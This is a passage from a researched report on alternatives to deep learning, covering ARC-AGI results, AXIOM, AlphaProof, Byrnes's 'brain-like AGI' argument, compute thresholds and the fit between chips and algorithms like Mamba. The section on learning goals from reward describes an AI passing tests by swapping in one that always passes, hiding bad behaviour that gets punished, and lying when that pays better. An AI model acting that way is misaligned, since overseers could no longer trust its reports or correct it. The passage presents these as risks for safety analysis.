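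ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, followed in March 2025. People need about five minutes for one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one of the originals. The table includes results reported in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) and the scores of two program-search systems listed in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026).

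| Entry | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber, 2020 | Hand-built program search | 20% | – |
| alijs, 2024 | Hand-built program search | 40% | – |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Language model writes Python programs | 43% | – |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | Test-time training | 53.5% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | Small network, no pretraining | 45% | 8% |
| Eric Pang, 2025 | Language model improves Python programs | 77.1% | 26.0% |
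| Jeremy Berman, 2025 | Language model improves instructions in English | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| NVARC, 2025 | Test-time training | – | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software, 2025 | Language model repeatedly revises its answers | – | 54% |

These scores do not all come from the same puzzles or budgets. In 2024, Kaggle entries ran without internet access on one graphics chip for about $10 per entry, while entrants who used commercial models could spend up to $10,000. NVARC scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Poetiq, a start-up, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The ranking of the methods is still fairly clear, because test-time training beat hand-built search in 2024 under the same Kaggle limits.

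It is less clear how well the newest models adapt to an unfamiliar rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning used the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to the numbers, even though its prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI. The foundation believes developers' models had trained on so many similar puzzles, perhaps millions of generated ones, that the hidden tests were no longer very new to them. If so, the scores overstate how well the models learn on the spot, though a model that had memorised only the published answers would still fail the hidden puzzles.

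### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the foundation used a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished it.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a good human player completes a level in $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI scores

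$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level. With twice as many actions as the person, it gets 25%, and with ten times as many it would get 1%. Later levels count for more. To save money, the foundation stops an attempt at five times the human number of actions.

These rules allow little blind search. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the earlier preview contest ranked entries by completed levels and used the number of actions only to break ties. An entry could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, enough to map much of it by trial and error.

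The best frontier model scored 0.5% at the launch. Six months later, a frontier model scored 99.9%, but the two tests used different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its actions and controls how much the model can remember between turns.

| Model | Date (2026) | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Hidden | ARC Prize's standard | 0.5% |
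| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Hidden | ARC Prize's standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public | ARC Prize's standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public | OpenAI's, with more memory | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Hidden | ARC Prize's standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Hidden | ARC Prize's standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Hidden | ARC Prize's, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

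OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the gap on the public games. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's resulting score of 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI used the public games, which are easier than the hidden games on which Opus was scored. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them, they were not made for the test, and they are reported with the score and the cost.

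Researchers used three of the public games to design a game-specific harness. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a different game. Much of that gain may therefore reflect the researchers' understanding of the games.

On the standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games. Measuring efficiency in actions leaves out that cost and everything the model learned in pretraining, though human players also bring years of experience.

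### Ndea and the meaning of program search

Chollet and Knoop also run a company, Ndea, that tries to turn program synthesis into a general method. Ndea says in its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that its first goal is to merge deep learning with program synthesis. A statement reposted by Zero G Talent calls the two equally important and compares program synthesis in 2025 with deep learning around 2012.

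Chollet has since described a more radical aim. In April 2026, Ndea quoted him as saying that it was trying to build "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", which he called Symbolic Descent. The name suggests a method that improves a symbolic program as gradient descent improves weights, but neither the name nor the quotation shows whether it works. Ndea also researches methods that keep gradient descent. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), Macfarlane, Clément Bonnet of Ndea and colleagues point out that hand-made programming languages take a lot of work and may not transfer to new kinds of problem.

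Whether Chollet's wider prediction holds depends on what counts as program search. When he released the puzzles, he suggested that deep learning could guide a search over programs and so avoid a combinatorial explosion. Pang's system does roughly this. Like AlphaEvolve, it has a language model propose and improve programs, and it keeps useful pieces in a growing library. Berman's system does the same with written instructions instead of programs, and a language model carries them out.

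The winners of the 2024 and 2025 Kaggle contests predicted the answer grids directly and produced no separate program. Chollet and colleagues still describe test-time training as a kind of program search in which the weights are the program, and a chain of thought as a program in natural language. The comparison is useful because all these systems try something, check it and revise it. But a definition this broad makes the prediction very hard to refute, and it obscures the main practical difference, which is that people can read Pang's Python and run it without the language model, but can't do this with adjusted weights.

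The game contests provide better evidence for Chollet's view. At the June 2026 milestone of the ARC-AGI-3 Kaggle contest, ARC Prize gave first place to The Duck, in which a small language model plays by writing and running Python. In the second- and third-placed entries, a model looked at the screen and chose actions directly. Tufa Labs, which developed The Duck, found that hand-made tools made it perform worse. GPT-6 Astra also summarised the games as logical rules in its own shorthand. Explicit programs and rules seem to help with unfamiliar games, but neural networks now write them, and hand-built search has not done as well.

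### AXIOM: learning without a neural network

AXIOM is a game-playing system that uses no neural network or gradient descent, so it departs much further from deep learning than AMI Labs plans to. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues built it at the American company VERSES (*AXIOM*, 2025). It starts by assuming that the screen shows objects that mostly move in simple ways, then uses Bayesian statistics to learn what the objects are and how they move.

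Suppose a ball falls towards a paddle. One part of AXIOM groups pixels of similar colour and position into objects, and a second sorts the objects into types, such as "ball". A third part holds a collection of simple movements. Each has the form

$$x_{t+1}=D_k x_t+b_k,$$

where $x_t$ describes the object's position and other features, and $D_k$ and $b_k$ define movement number $k$, such as falling or sliding left. The last part learns when one movement gives way to another and when the player scores, for example that a ball close to the paddle starts moving upwards.

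AXIOM updates these parts after every frame. If an existing movement fits what happened well enough, AXIOM adjusts it slightly. Otherwise it adds a new one. Every 500 frames it also tries to merge the situations it has learned. For example, after missing the ball in three places, it can merge the three events into a general rule that it loses points when the ball reaches the bottom of the screen. To choose an action, it simulates many possible sequences of actions and favors those it expects to yield points or useful information.

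Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten small games. Each system played each game for 10,000 steps. Its score for a game is the total over all those steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
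| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six of the ten games and tied for it in two. Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as its rivals in every game, but their figures show at least one rival with a higher average in Cross and Drive. AXIOM's large leads in Gold and Hunt depended on merging, without which its scores fell to 45 and 48. Its average was higher without its preference for useful information in eight games, though often by less than the variation between runs.

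AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It takes 18 milliseconds to learn from each step and another 252 to 534 to plan, so ten thousand steps would take about 45 to 92 minutes. On the same type of chip, BBF would take 23 minutes and DreamerV3 nearly three hours. AXIOM learns from less experience than BBF in most of these games but uses more computing time per step.

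The choice of games favours AXIOM. Heins and colleagues designed them with single-coloured objects and simple movements, as AXIOM assumes. They also confirmed that in games where the deep learning systems seemed to learn nothing in 10,000 steps, those systems did improve with more steps. Halfway through some runs of one game, the researchers changed the objects' colours, and AXIOM had to learn the objects' behaviour again unless someone had prepared it for the change.

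The code and games are public, so outsiders can repeat the experiment, but one study by AXIOM's own developers is weak evidence for a general method. They had not tried AXIOM on complicated control tasks and left Atari games and Minecraft to future work. They want a later system to discover for itself the assumptions that people built into this one. That is the hard part, and "The Bitter Lesson" would predict trouble there. ARC-AGI-3 would be a good outside test because its games also consist of coloured shapes. It would also be a demanding one, since a person may need only a few dozen actions to complete a level.

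### AlphaProof: a network proposes and a checker decides

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems, combines a neural network with symbolic software. The network suggests steps in a proof, and Lean's proof checker accepts or rejects them. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes the method.

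For example, to prove that $n^2+n$ is even for every whole number $n$, the network might suggest rewriting it as $n(n+1)$ and then treating even and odd $n$ separately. Lean confirms that the rewriting is valid and keeps track of the two remaining cases. If the network deals only with even $n$, Lean rejects the proof, and the search can go back and try another step. With ten plausible steps at each point, a 20-step proof has $10^{20}$ possible paths, so the search depends on the network to pick the few worth exploring.

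To train AlphaProof, the team automatically translated mathematical problems into 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). The system tried to prove them, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever led to a proof that Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems, equivalent to a silver medal. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) notes that this took several days of computation, whereas human contestants get nine hours. People translated the contest problems into Lean.

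AlphaProof does not replace deep learning in any of the four senses, because its network still learns by gradient descent. It uses a neural network to search for proofs and a separate program to check them, which is also the division of work planned for Safeguarded AI.

The combination soon lost its lead in the contest. In 2025, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level by writing ordinary mathematical prose, which people had to mark, whereas Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs. The check on Python programs in the ARC contests is weaker, because a program can fit all the examples and still have the wrong rule.

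### What the same score means for different systems

With only 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model solved 45% of the original ARC puzzles, slightly more than Greenblatt's system did with GPT-4o. That is impressive for its size, but the network can only solve such puzzles, while GPT-4o could also write letters and translate. A specialised system's high score shows that its method suits the task, but the same score from a general model is evidence of wider ability, provided its developers did not train it heavily on similar tasks.

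Head-to-head tests are better at refuting claims that a method can't do something than at settling broader arguments. In 2024 Chollet and colleagues still argued that years of building larger models had brought no progress towards general intelligence. Models that reason at length have since overcome the weakness their puzzles exposed. This doesn't settle the larger argument, because the new models also use computing power differently when answering. ARC Prize declines to call GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

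To replace frontier models, a single alternative system would have to do well on many unrelated tests like those in Epoch AI's index. AXIOM could not attempt most of them because it cannot read the questions.

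## Brain-like AI: a successor that could be less safe

AXIOM learned small games from little experience but could do nothing else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, worries about a method that learns as efficiently and can master anything a person can. In his two-part essay "Foom & Doom" (2025), he argues that such a method would overtake today's language models because it would learn better, whether or not anyone had made it safe. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities.

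Byrnes calls the successor "brain-like AGI", meaning general AI that uses the same learning tricks as the human brain. He does not mean a scan of a brain or a simulation of its neurons. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) compares it to MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games by planning and by trial and error. The successor would have a different training objective and architecture, but it could still be a kind of neural network.

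The argument has five premises: language models will not reach superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything), a fairly simple learning algorithm can reach it, that algorithm will need little computing power, it will go from obscure to superhuman quickly, and it will get its goals from reward.

### The limits of imitation

Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their ability from imitating human text, which limits them to roughly what people already know. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a network will write a correct version of a hard mathematical proof. The probability is $10^{-50}$ for an untrained network, $10^{-3}$ after pretraining, and 0.3 after reinforcement learning as well. Pretraining therefore supplies 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%, a little less than the 99% he claims. That share depends on counting in factors of ten. Someone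 who needed the proof would care much more about the step from 0.1% to 30%, which comes from reinforcement learning.

He also argues that imitation can't produce continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so it forgets what a user taught it after the conversation ends. To imitate a student whose brain changes over months of study, a network with fixed weights would have to simulate all those changes while predicting the next word. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes leaves open whether engineers could add the ability with outside code that keeps collecting data and retraining the model.

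Progress in 2026 has weakened this premise but not refuted it. Frontier models became much better at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, but playing a game does not change their weights. Byrnes proposes a much harder test, which is whether an AI could found a company and build it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. The best models of late 2026 still fell short of an employee's standard on real tasks at Epoch AI.

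### The brain as proof that another method exists

Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer of about 100 million repeating units, as one learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which must also describe the rest of the body, and it has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain developed farming, science and rockets, so he concludes that a fairly simple design can learn almost anything.

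The genome sets only a loose limit on how complicated the brain's design can be. Its roughly 3 billion letters carry two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total, while the training program for a small language model fits into a few thousand lines of code. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote a detailed reply to Byrnes, thinks the brain is much more complex than a language model.

A partial copy of the brain might not work even partly. The brain evolved in small steps, and each part was probably useful when it appeared, but engineers copy things in a different order. Steam engines also developed gradually from cruder ones, yet someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in place.

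The brain proves that the algorithm exists, but researchers may still be far from finding it. Neuroscientists have dozens of competing theories of the cortex, and the simulations based on them are still rudimentary. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new method would take 5 to 25 years. Nothing made public in 2026 looks like a working version.

### A gaming card instead of a data centre

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed, and perhaps even train it. He expects training to need a thousandth of the computation that went into the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, so the successor would take $2\times10^{22}$. Ten of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at about $10^{15}$ operations a second each, would need

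$$\frac{2\times10^{22}}{10\times10^{15}}=2\times10^{6}\text{ seconds},$$

or 23 days at full speed. A rough estimate of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime is 15 times higher, but even that much cost only about $200,000 in 2025.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would fill about 3,000 gaming cards that have 32 gigabytes of memory apiece. Byrnes's guess can be right only if most connections don't need their own stored number.

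The history of deep learning also gives the premise little support. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each had helped, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the progress to innovations that help more as computing power grows.

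The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, had limited access to the best chips and trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta had used 30.8 million on faster chips for Llama 3.1-405B. But Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* points out that DeepSeek's most important improvements work best at scale. Byrnes replies that we can learn little from these trends about a different learning algorithm. He may be right, but then his figure rests mainly on his own theory of the brain. The gains of 2026 don't support his figure, because they came from very large models.

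### From obscure to superhuman

Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive version of brain-like AI to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years. Language models became useful early because they could copy what people had written. A reward learner has to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go without human games. Byrnes thinks that once such a system can do valuable intellectual work, it already has nearly everything it needs to surpass people.

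Greenblatt expects weaker versions to come first. Developers would run them on large clusters and combine them with language models, so abilities would rise over roughly six months to a few years. He estimates from a related Go program that going from skilled human play to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. For Byrnes's ten-chip project, that would mean 300 to 3,000 chips. A lone researcher couldn't afford that many, but a large AI company already has them, so the need for more chips gives the world less extra time than it seems to.

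In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that researchers usually find most of a method's efficiency early. He estimates that, beyond the switch to transformers, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to only about a tenfold gain. The cost of matching GPT-2, for example, fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, a factor of roughly 600. He suggests this might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips and 8 from better data. A brain-like system would not depend on human data in the same way, so it would have less to gain from slow refinement. Byrnes says he is not an expert on the subject and calls the comparison weak evidence.

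AI's growing role in research makes a fast transition more plausible, because AI would also speed up work on a successor. But OpenAI's agents already complete many short research tasks alone, which is evidence against Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines. If language models find the new method, the companies that run them may be less surprised by it.

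### Learning what to want from reward

Byrnes thinks imitation is the main reason today's models mostly behave decently, since the people they copy are usually not planning a betrayal when they are nice. A reward learner treats what it sees as information rather than as behaviour to copy. If it watches someone queue for ice cream, it learns how to get ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it wants some. Watching honest people likewise teaches it what honesty achieves, but it may lie when lying would achieve more.

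A brain-like AI's goals come from a reward function, code that scores what happens. If the code gives a high score when a program passes its tests, the system can earn full marks by replacing the tests with one that always passes. If people punish the bad behaviour they notice, they also reward the system for hiding it. A system that learns continually keeps changing its weights, so it may no longer behave as it did when people tested it.

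Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable, because people also learn from reward and most of them care about others. He thinks the genome builds compassion into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he is trying to work out what that code is.

Current models give little evidence about this premise. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says his main worry is about far more capable future systems. The *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026) came about because the interviewer was surprised that Anthropic's coding agent had become so capable while remaining friendly. If the agent is friendly because it imitates people, its friendliness is little evidence about how a system that doesn't imitate them would behave.

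The hacking incidents of 2026 support Byrnes's concern about reward, but they make language models look less safe by comparison. Byrnes doesn't recommend relying on language models either. He expects they could become superintelligent only with much more reinforcement learning and some form of continual learning, which would remove the reasons they are safer now.

Greenblatt objects that developers could mix imitation into almost any new method, and would do so because it gives useful results sooner. Byrnes answers that repeating what others say would get in the way of understanding it. The history of computer Go partly supports both views. The first AlphaGo learned from human games and beat a world-class professional. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, then beat that version 100 to 0. So imitation could well make the transition more gradual, but developers might drop it, and lose its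 safety benefits, once it limited performance.

### Would the successor be so different?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) addresses people who think AI is not an urgent concern because general AI needs a new paradigm. He asks how new that paradigm would have to be. He draws a family tree of methods, from neural networks (1950s) through modern deep learning (2010) and transformers (2017) to models that reason at length (2024). Since the brain is a neural network, he thinks general AI will very likely use one too, and will probably use deep learning. A successor might therefore branch off only at the transformer.

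To estimate when it might arrive, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it already has. If the last advance of a given size came $a$ years ago, the chance of another within $t$ years is

$$\frac{t}{a+t}.$$

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Deep learning was 16 years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as that within a little over five years. The result depends on which advance one counts from, and the rule uses no knowledge of AI, but it is still a fair reply to someone who is sure that a new paradigm is decades away.

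Alexander also expects companies to stick with language models as long as larger models keep getting better. If progress stalled, he thinks companies would try existing alternatives, and the most successful one would continue from about the level language models had reached, using the same data centres. He concludes that extrapolating from today's language models is the best way to forecast AI, even if they never become general AI.

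Alexander's essay is about timing, and he doesn't claim that the successor would be safe. Byrnes could accept most of the family tree, since he counts brain-like AI as machine learning. AlphaZero and chatbots both use deep learning, but only chatbots learned from human writing. Byrnes and Alexander disagree more about who would build the successor. Alexander expects the large companies to do it, while Byrnes thinks a small group could, possibly with nobody watching.

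### What compute rules would miss

Several laws use training computation to decide which models need close attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at $10^{26}$. Byrnes's system would need 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of the Californian one. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities, but only if it knows the model exists. A treaty that limited large training runs would miss Byrnes's system too. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people or groups could train such a system once the method was known.

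These rules make more sense for deep learning. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes the importance of scale in past progress as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic research won't work unless computing power is limited too.

Fixed thresholds can go out of date even without a new paradigm. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At the lower rate, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today would need about $6\times10^{24}$ a year later, below both thresholds. A critic in the forum discussion replied that the estimate depends mostly on Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability. At the older estimate of threefold a year, a tenfold drop takes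 about two years.

Governments could instead regulate AI systems by their tested abilities. This would help with a model whose weights stay fixed, but a continual learner could lack a dangerous skill when tested and learn it later.

### Research that speeds up the wrong successor

Byrnes thinks the main bottleneck for brain-like AI is research on small experimental systems, which researchers publish openly. Many of these researchers describe their work as making AI more controllable, robust or interpretable, and he believes most are sincere. They can also present themselves as natural allies of campaigners who want to stop language models. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group opposes more capable AI, whatever method produces it.

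The same concern applies to companies that want to move beyond language models. AMI Labs promises to publish its research, and Ndea wants an alternative to deep learning. Neither is building quite what Byrnes describes, but a discovery about efficient learning would be useful to people with no interest in its safeguards. Secrecy also has risks, because outsiders can't look for dangers in a method they have never seen. Byrnes considers restrictions on publishing unrealistic and notes that an encryption algorithm once spread despite the United States' attempt to stop its export.

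A partial solution is to study the brain's motivations separately from how it learns. In the revised *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* (2026), Byrnes attributes most of the learning to the cortex and motivation to older structures, the hypothalamus and brainstem. Researchers could publish work on how those structures produce compassion without explaining how the cortex learns. The two may not be fully separable, but the distinction gives researchers a reason to work on reward functions before anyone has the learning algorithm.

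### Telling a safer successor from a stronger one

Researchers can ask several questions about a design before anyone builds it at full size. The table applies them to today's language models, to Scientist AI and to the system Byrnes expects.

| Question | Language model with reinforcement learning | Scientist AI | Brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do its goals come from? | Human text, then reward | It should have none | Reward |
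| Does training favour getting results in the world? | Increasingly | No | Yes, from the start |
| Does it change after testing? | Usually only when developers update it | Only in a new training run | Constantly |
| What supports the claim that it is safe? | Tests and monitoring | A mathematical argument that depends on unmeasured quantities | Nothing yet; nobody knows a safe reward function |
| Who could build it? | A few companies | An organisation with a very large budget | Perhaps tens of thousands of people or groups |

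The questions about goals and training matter most, because a system that cares about people and one that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave can behave equally well in a test. Small prototypes can show that a reward function fails, but not that it will still work in a system clever enough to find loopholes its designers missed.

Showing that a successor scores better, learns faster or costs less doesn't settle any of these questions in its favour. Claiming that it is "controllable" doesn't either, unless its goals are good. Efficiency can even be a drawback, because more people can build a design without the safeguards if it needs fewer chips.

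## Chips, software and capital built for neural networks

Byrnes's brain-like AI would need few chips. A method that needs many chips would have to run, at least at first, on those designed for neural networks, with software written for them. It would also compete with systems whose data centres are already paid for. These advantages for neural networks can produce lock-in, where a technology stays dominant because people have built so much around it.

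### The hardware lottery

In "The Hardware Lottery", Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. An idea that suits the chips badly is slow to test, so researchers run fewer experiments and use smaller models, which makes the idea look weak. Few people then work on it, and chip makers have little reason to support it.

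For decades, the available hardware was poorly suited to neural networks. By the late 1980s researchers knew how to train networks with several layers, but ordinary processors could do only a few operations at a time. Companies developed graphics processors (GPUs) for video games to repeat the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels, and neural networks need similar arithmetic. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognises cats, and that a year later another team did so with two cores and four GPUs.

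She thinks today's chips favour common neural networks even over unusual ones. In a capsule network, small groups of artificial neurons represent the parts of an object and their positions, and a routing step determines which parts belong together. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by specialists in computer design, calls an idea that doesn't suit current chips "at best a high-risk long shot".

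Designing a chip for such an idea is risky. Hooker estimated that developing one costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and that the chip must then stay useful for about three more years to justify the expense. Its designers therefore have to guess what people will want to run five or six years ahead. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips specialised for transformers could hold back methods such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

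*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful. It suggests that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would give manufacturers a market. This approach should work best for methods close to what manufacturers already plan, such as networks in which many weights are zero.

Hooker's argument qualifies "The Bitter Lesson", because the cost of computing has fallen much faster for some operations than for others. Her argument is hard to test, since an idea that failed on the available chips might also have failed on ideal ones.

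### Matrix multiplication and branching search

NVIDIA's H100 chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. To keep the chip busy, a program has to use each number it reads in many calculations.

Multiplying large matrices does this well, because each number in one matrix meets a whole row or column of the other. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, at two bytes per number, the chip needs

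$$2\times4096^3\approx1.4\times10^{11}\ \text{operations}\quad\text{and}\quad3\times4096^2\times2\approx10^8\ \text{bytes}.$$

That is about 1,365 operations per byte. At full speed the arithmetic takes 139 microseconds and the memory traffic takes 30, so memory doesn't limit the chip's speed.

Suppose a program searches a large tree of possible proofs. It has to read a 32-byte record and do four operations to choose a branch before it can read the next record. This is one operation for every eight bytes. If each read takes half a microsecond, the search reads 278 records in the time the matrix multiplication takes.

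Running thousands of searches at once hides some of the waiting, but GPUs execute each instruction for a group of 32 searches at a time. If all 32 take different branches, the chip runs the branches one after another, and most of that group's capacity goes unused. Proof checking has the same problem, because proofs differ in shape and each step can depend on earlier ones.

Sparse graphs waste capacity in another way. A million web pages with ten links each have 10 million links, but a full matrix of possible links has a trillion cells, nearly all of them zero. A program can store just the links, but they are then scattered in memory. The GPU may have to read 32 bytes to get one two-byte number, which wastes 15/16 of what it reads.

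Ordinary processors handle branching better than AI chips, and AI data centres contain both. AlphaProof and Safeguarded AI can therefore run their networks on AI chips and check proofs on ordinary processors. AMI Labs and LawZero train neural networks, so existing chips suit them. The disadvantage falls mainly on pure program synthesis, which must run large searches without a neural network to narrow the options.

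### How Mamba had to fit the chip

State-space models are a deep learning alternative to the transformer that changes the architecture but keeps gradient descent. Even so, their designers had to redesign them several times to suit GPUs.

When a transformer generates a token, it compares that token with all the earlier ones, a process called attention. To do this, it stores a record of each token, which takes about 131 kilobytes in a typical model with 8 billion weights, or 13 gigabytes for a document of 100,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the text doubles the memory needed and roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

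A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size instead. In simplified form, each token $x_t$ changes the summary $h$ as follows:

$$h_t=\alpha_t h_{t-1}+\gamma_t B_t x_t .$$

Here $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old summary to keep, while $\gamma_t$ and $B_t$ set how to add the new token. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.5, a stored value of 8 fades to 4 and then to 2. If $\alpha_t$ is close to 1, the value lasts much longer.

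Each summary depends on the one before, which is awkward for a chip that works best on many things at once. Earlier state-space models used the same update for every token, which allowed a mathematical shortcut. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, gave up the shortcut so that the model could choose what to remember, and needed another way to make it fast. They used the fact that two successive updates, $h\to a_1h+b_1$ and $h\to a_2h+b_2$, combine into one:

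$$h\to a_1a_2h+a_2b_1+b_2 .$$

A GPU can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,024 tokens. Gu and Dao also kept the summaries in the chip's small, fast memory and wrote only the results to the slower main memory. *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025), a survey of state-space models, reports a resulting speed-up of 20 to 40 times. Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers, and a version with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size.

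Mamba still made little use of tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that only multiply matrices. For Mamba-2, in 2024, Dao and Gu replaced the separate $\alpha_t$ for each number in the summary with a single $\alpha_t$ for all of them. This let them write the computation as matrix multiplication and made training faster, but made the model less flexible.

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) restored the ability to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which earlier simplifications had removed. A model could do this by starting its summary at 1 and flipping the sign whenever it reads a 1. Mamba-2 can't learn to do this because it multiplies the summary by a positive $\alpha_t$, which never changes the sign. Mamba-3 can also rotate the summary, and half a turn flips the sign. It solved the task perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

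Lahoti and colleagues also found a use for idle computing capacity. When Mamba writes a token, the GPU does about five operations for each two-byte number in the summary, or 2.5 per byte, which is less than 1% of what an H100 could do in that time. They turned the update into a small matrix multiplication with up to four times as much arithmetic. The time per update rose only from 0.156 to 0.179 milliseconds, because memory had been limiting the speed.

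The table compares models with about 1.5 billion weights, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The last two columns show scores on tests of whether a model can find facts in a text it has just read.

| Model | Average on language tests | Facts from web pages | Facts from less structured documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4% | 48.9% | 58.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7% | 30.7% | 23.7% |
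| Mamba-3, basic | 56.4% | 28.5% | 23.4% |
| Mamba-3 with the matrix update | 57.6% | 36.3% | 29.3% |
| Hybrid of basic Mamba-3 and attention | – | 58.5% | 65.9% |

In a separate speed test, basic Mamba-3 took about as long as a transformer of similar size to process a prompt and generate text at 512 tokens, and was seven times faster at 16,384. But the transformer processed the prompt faster at every length tested, probably because it can do most of that work as large matrix multiplications.

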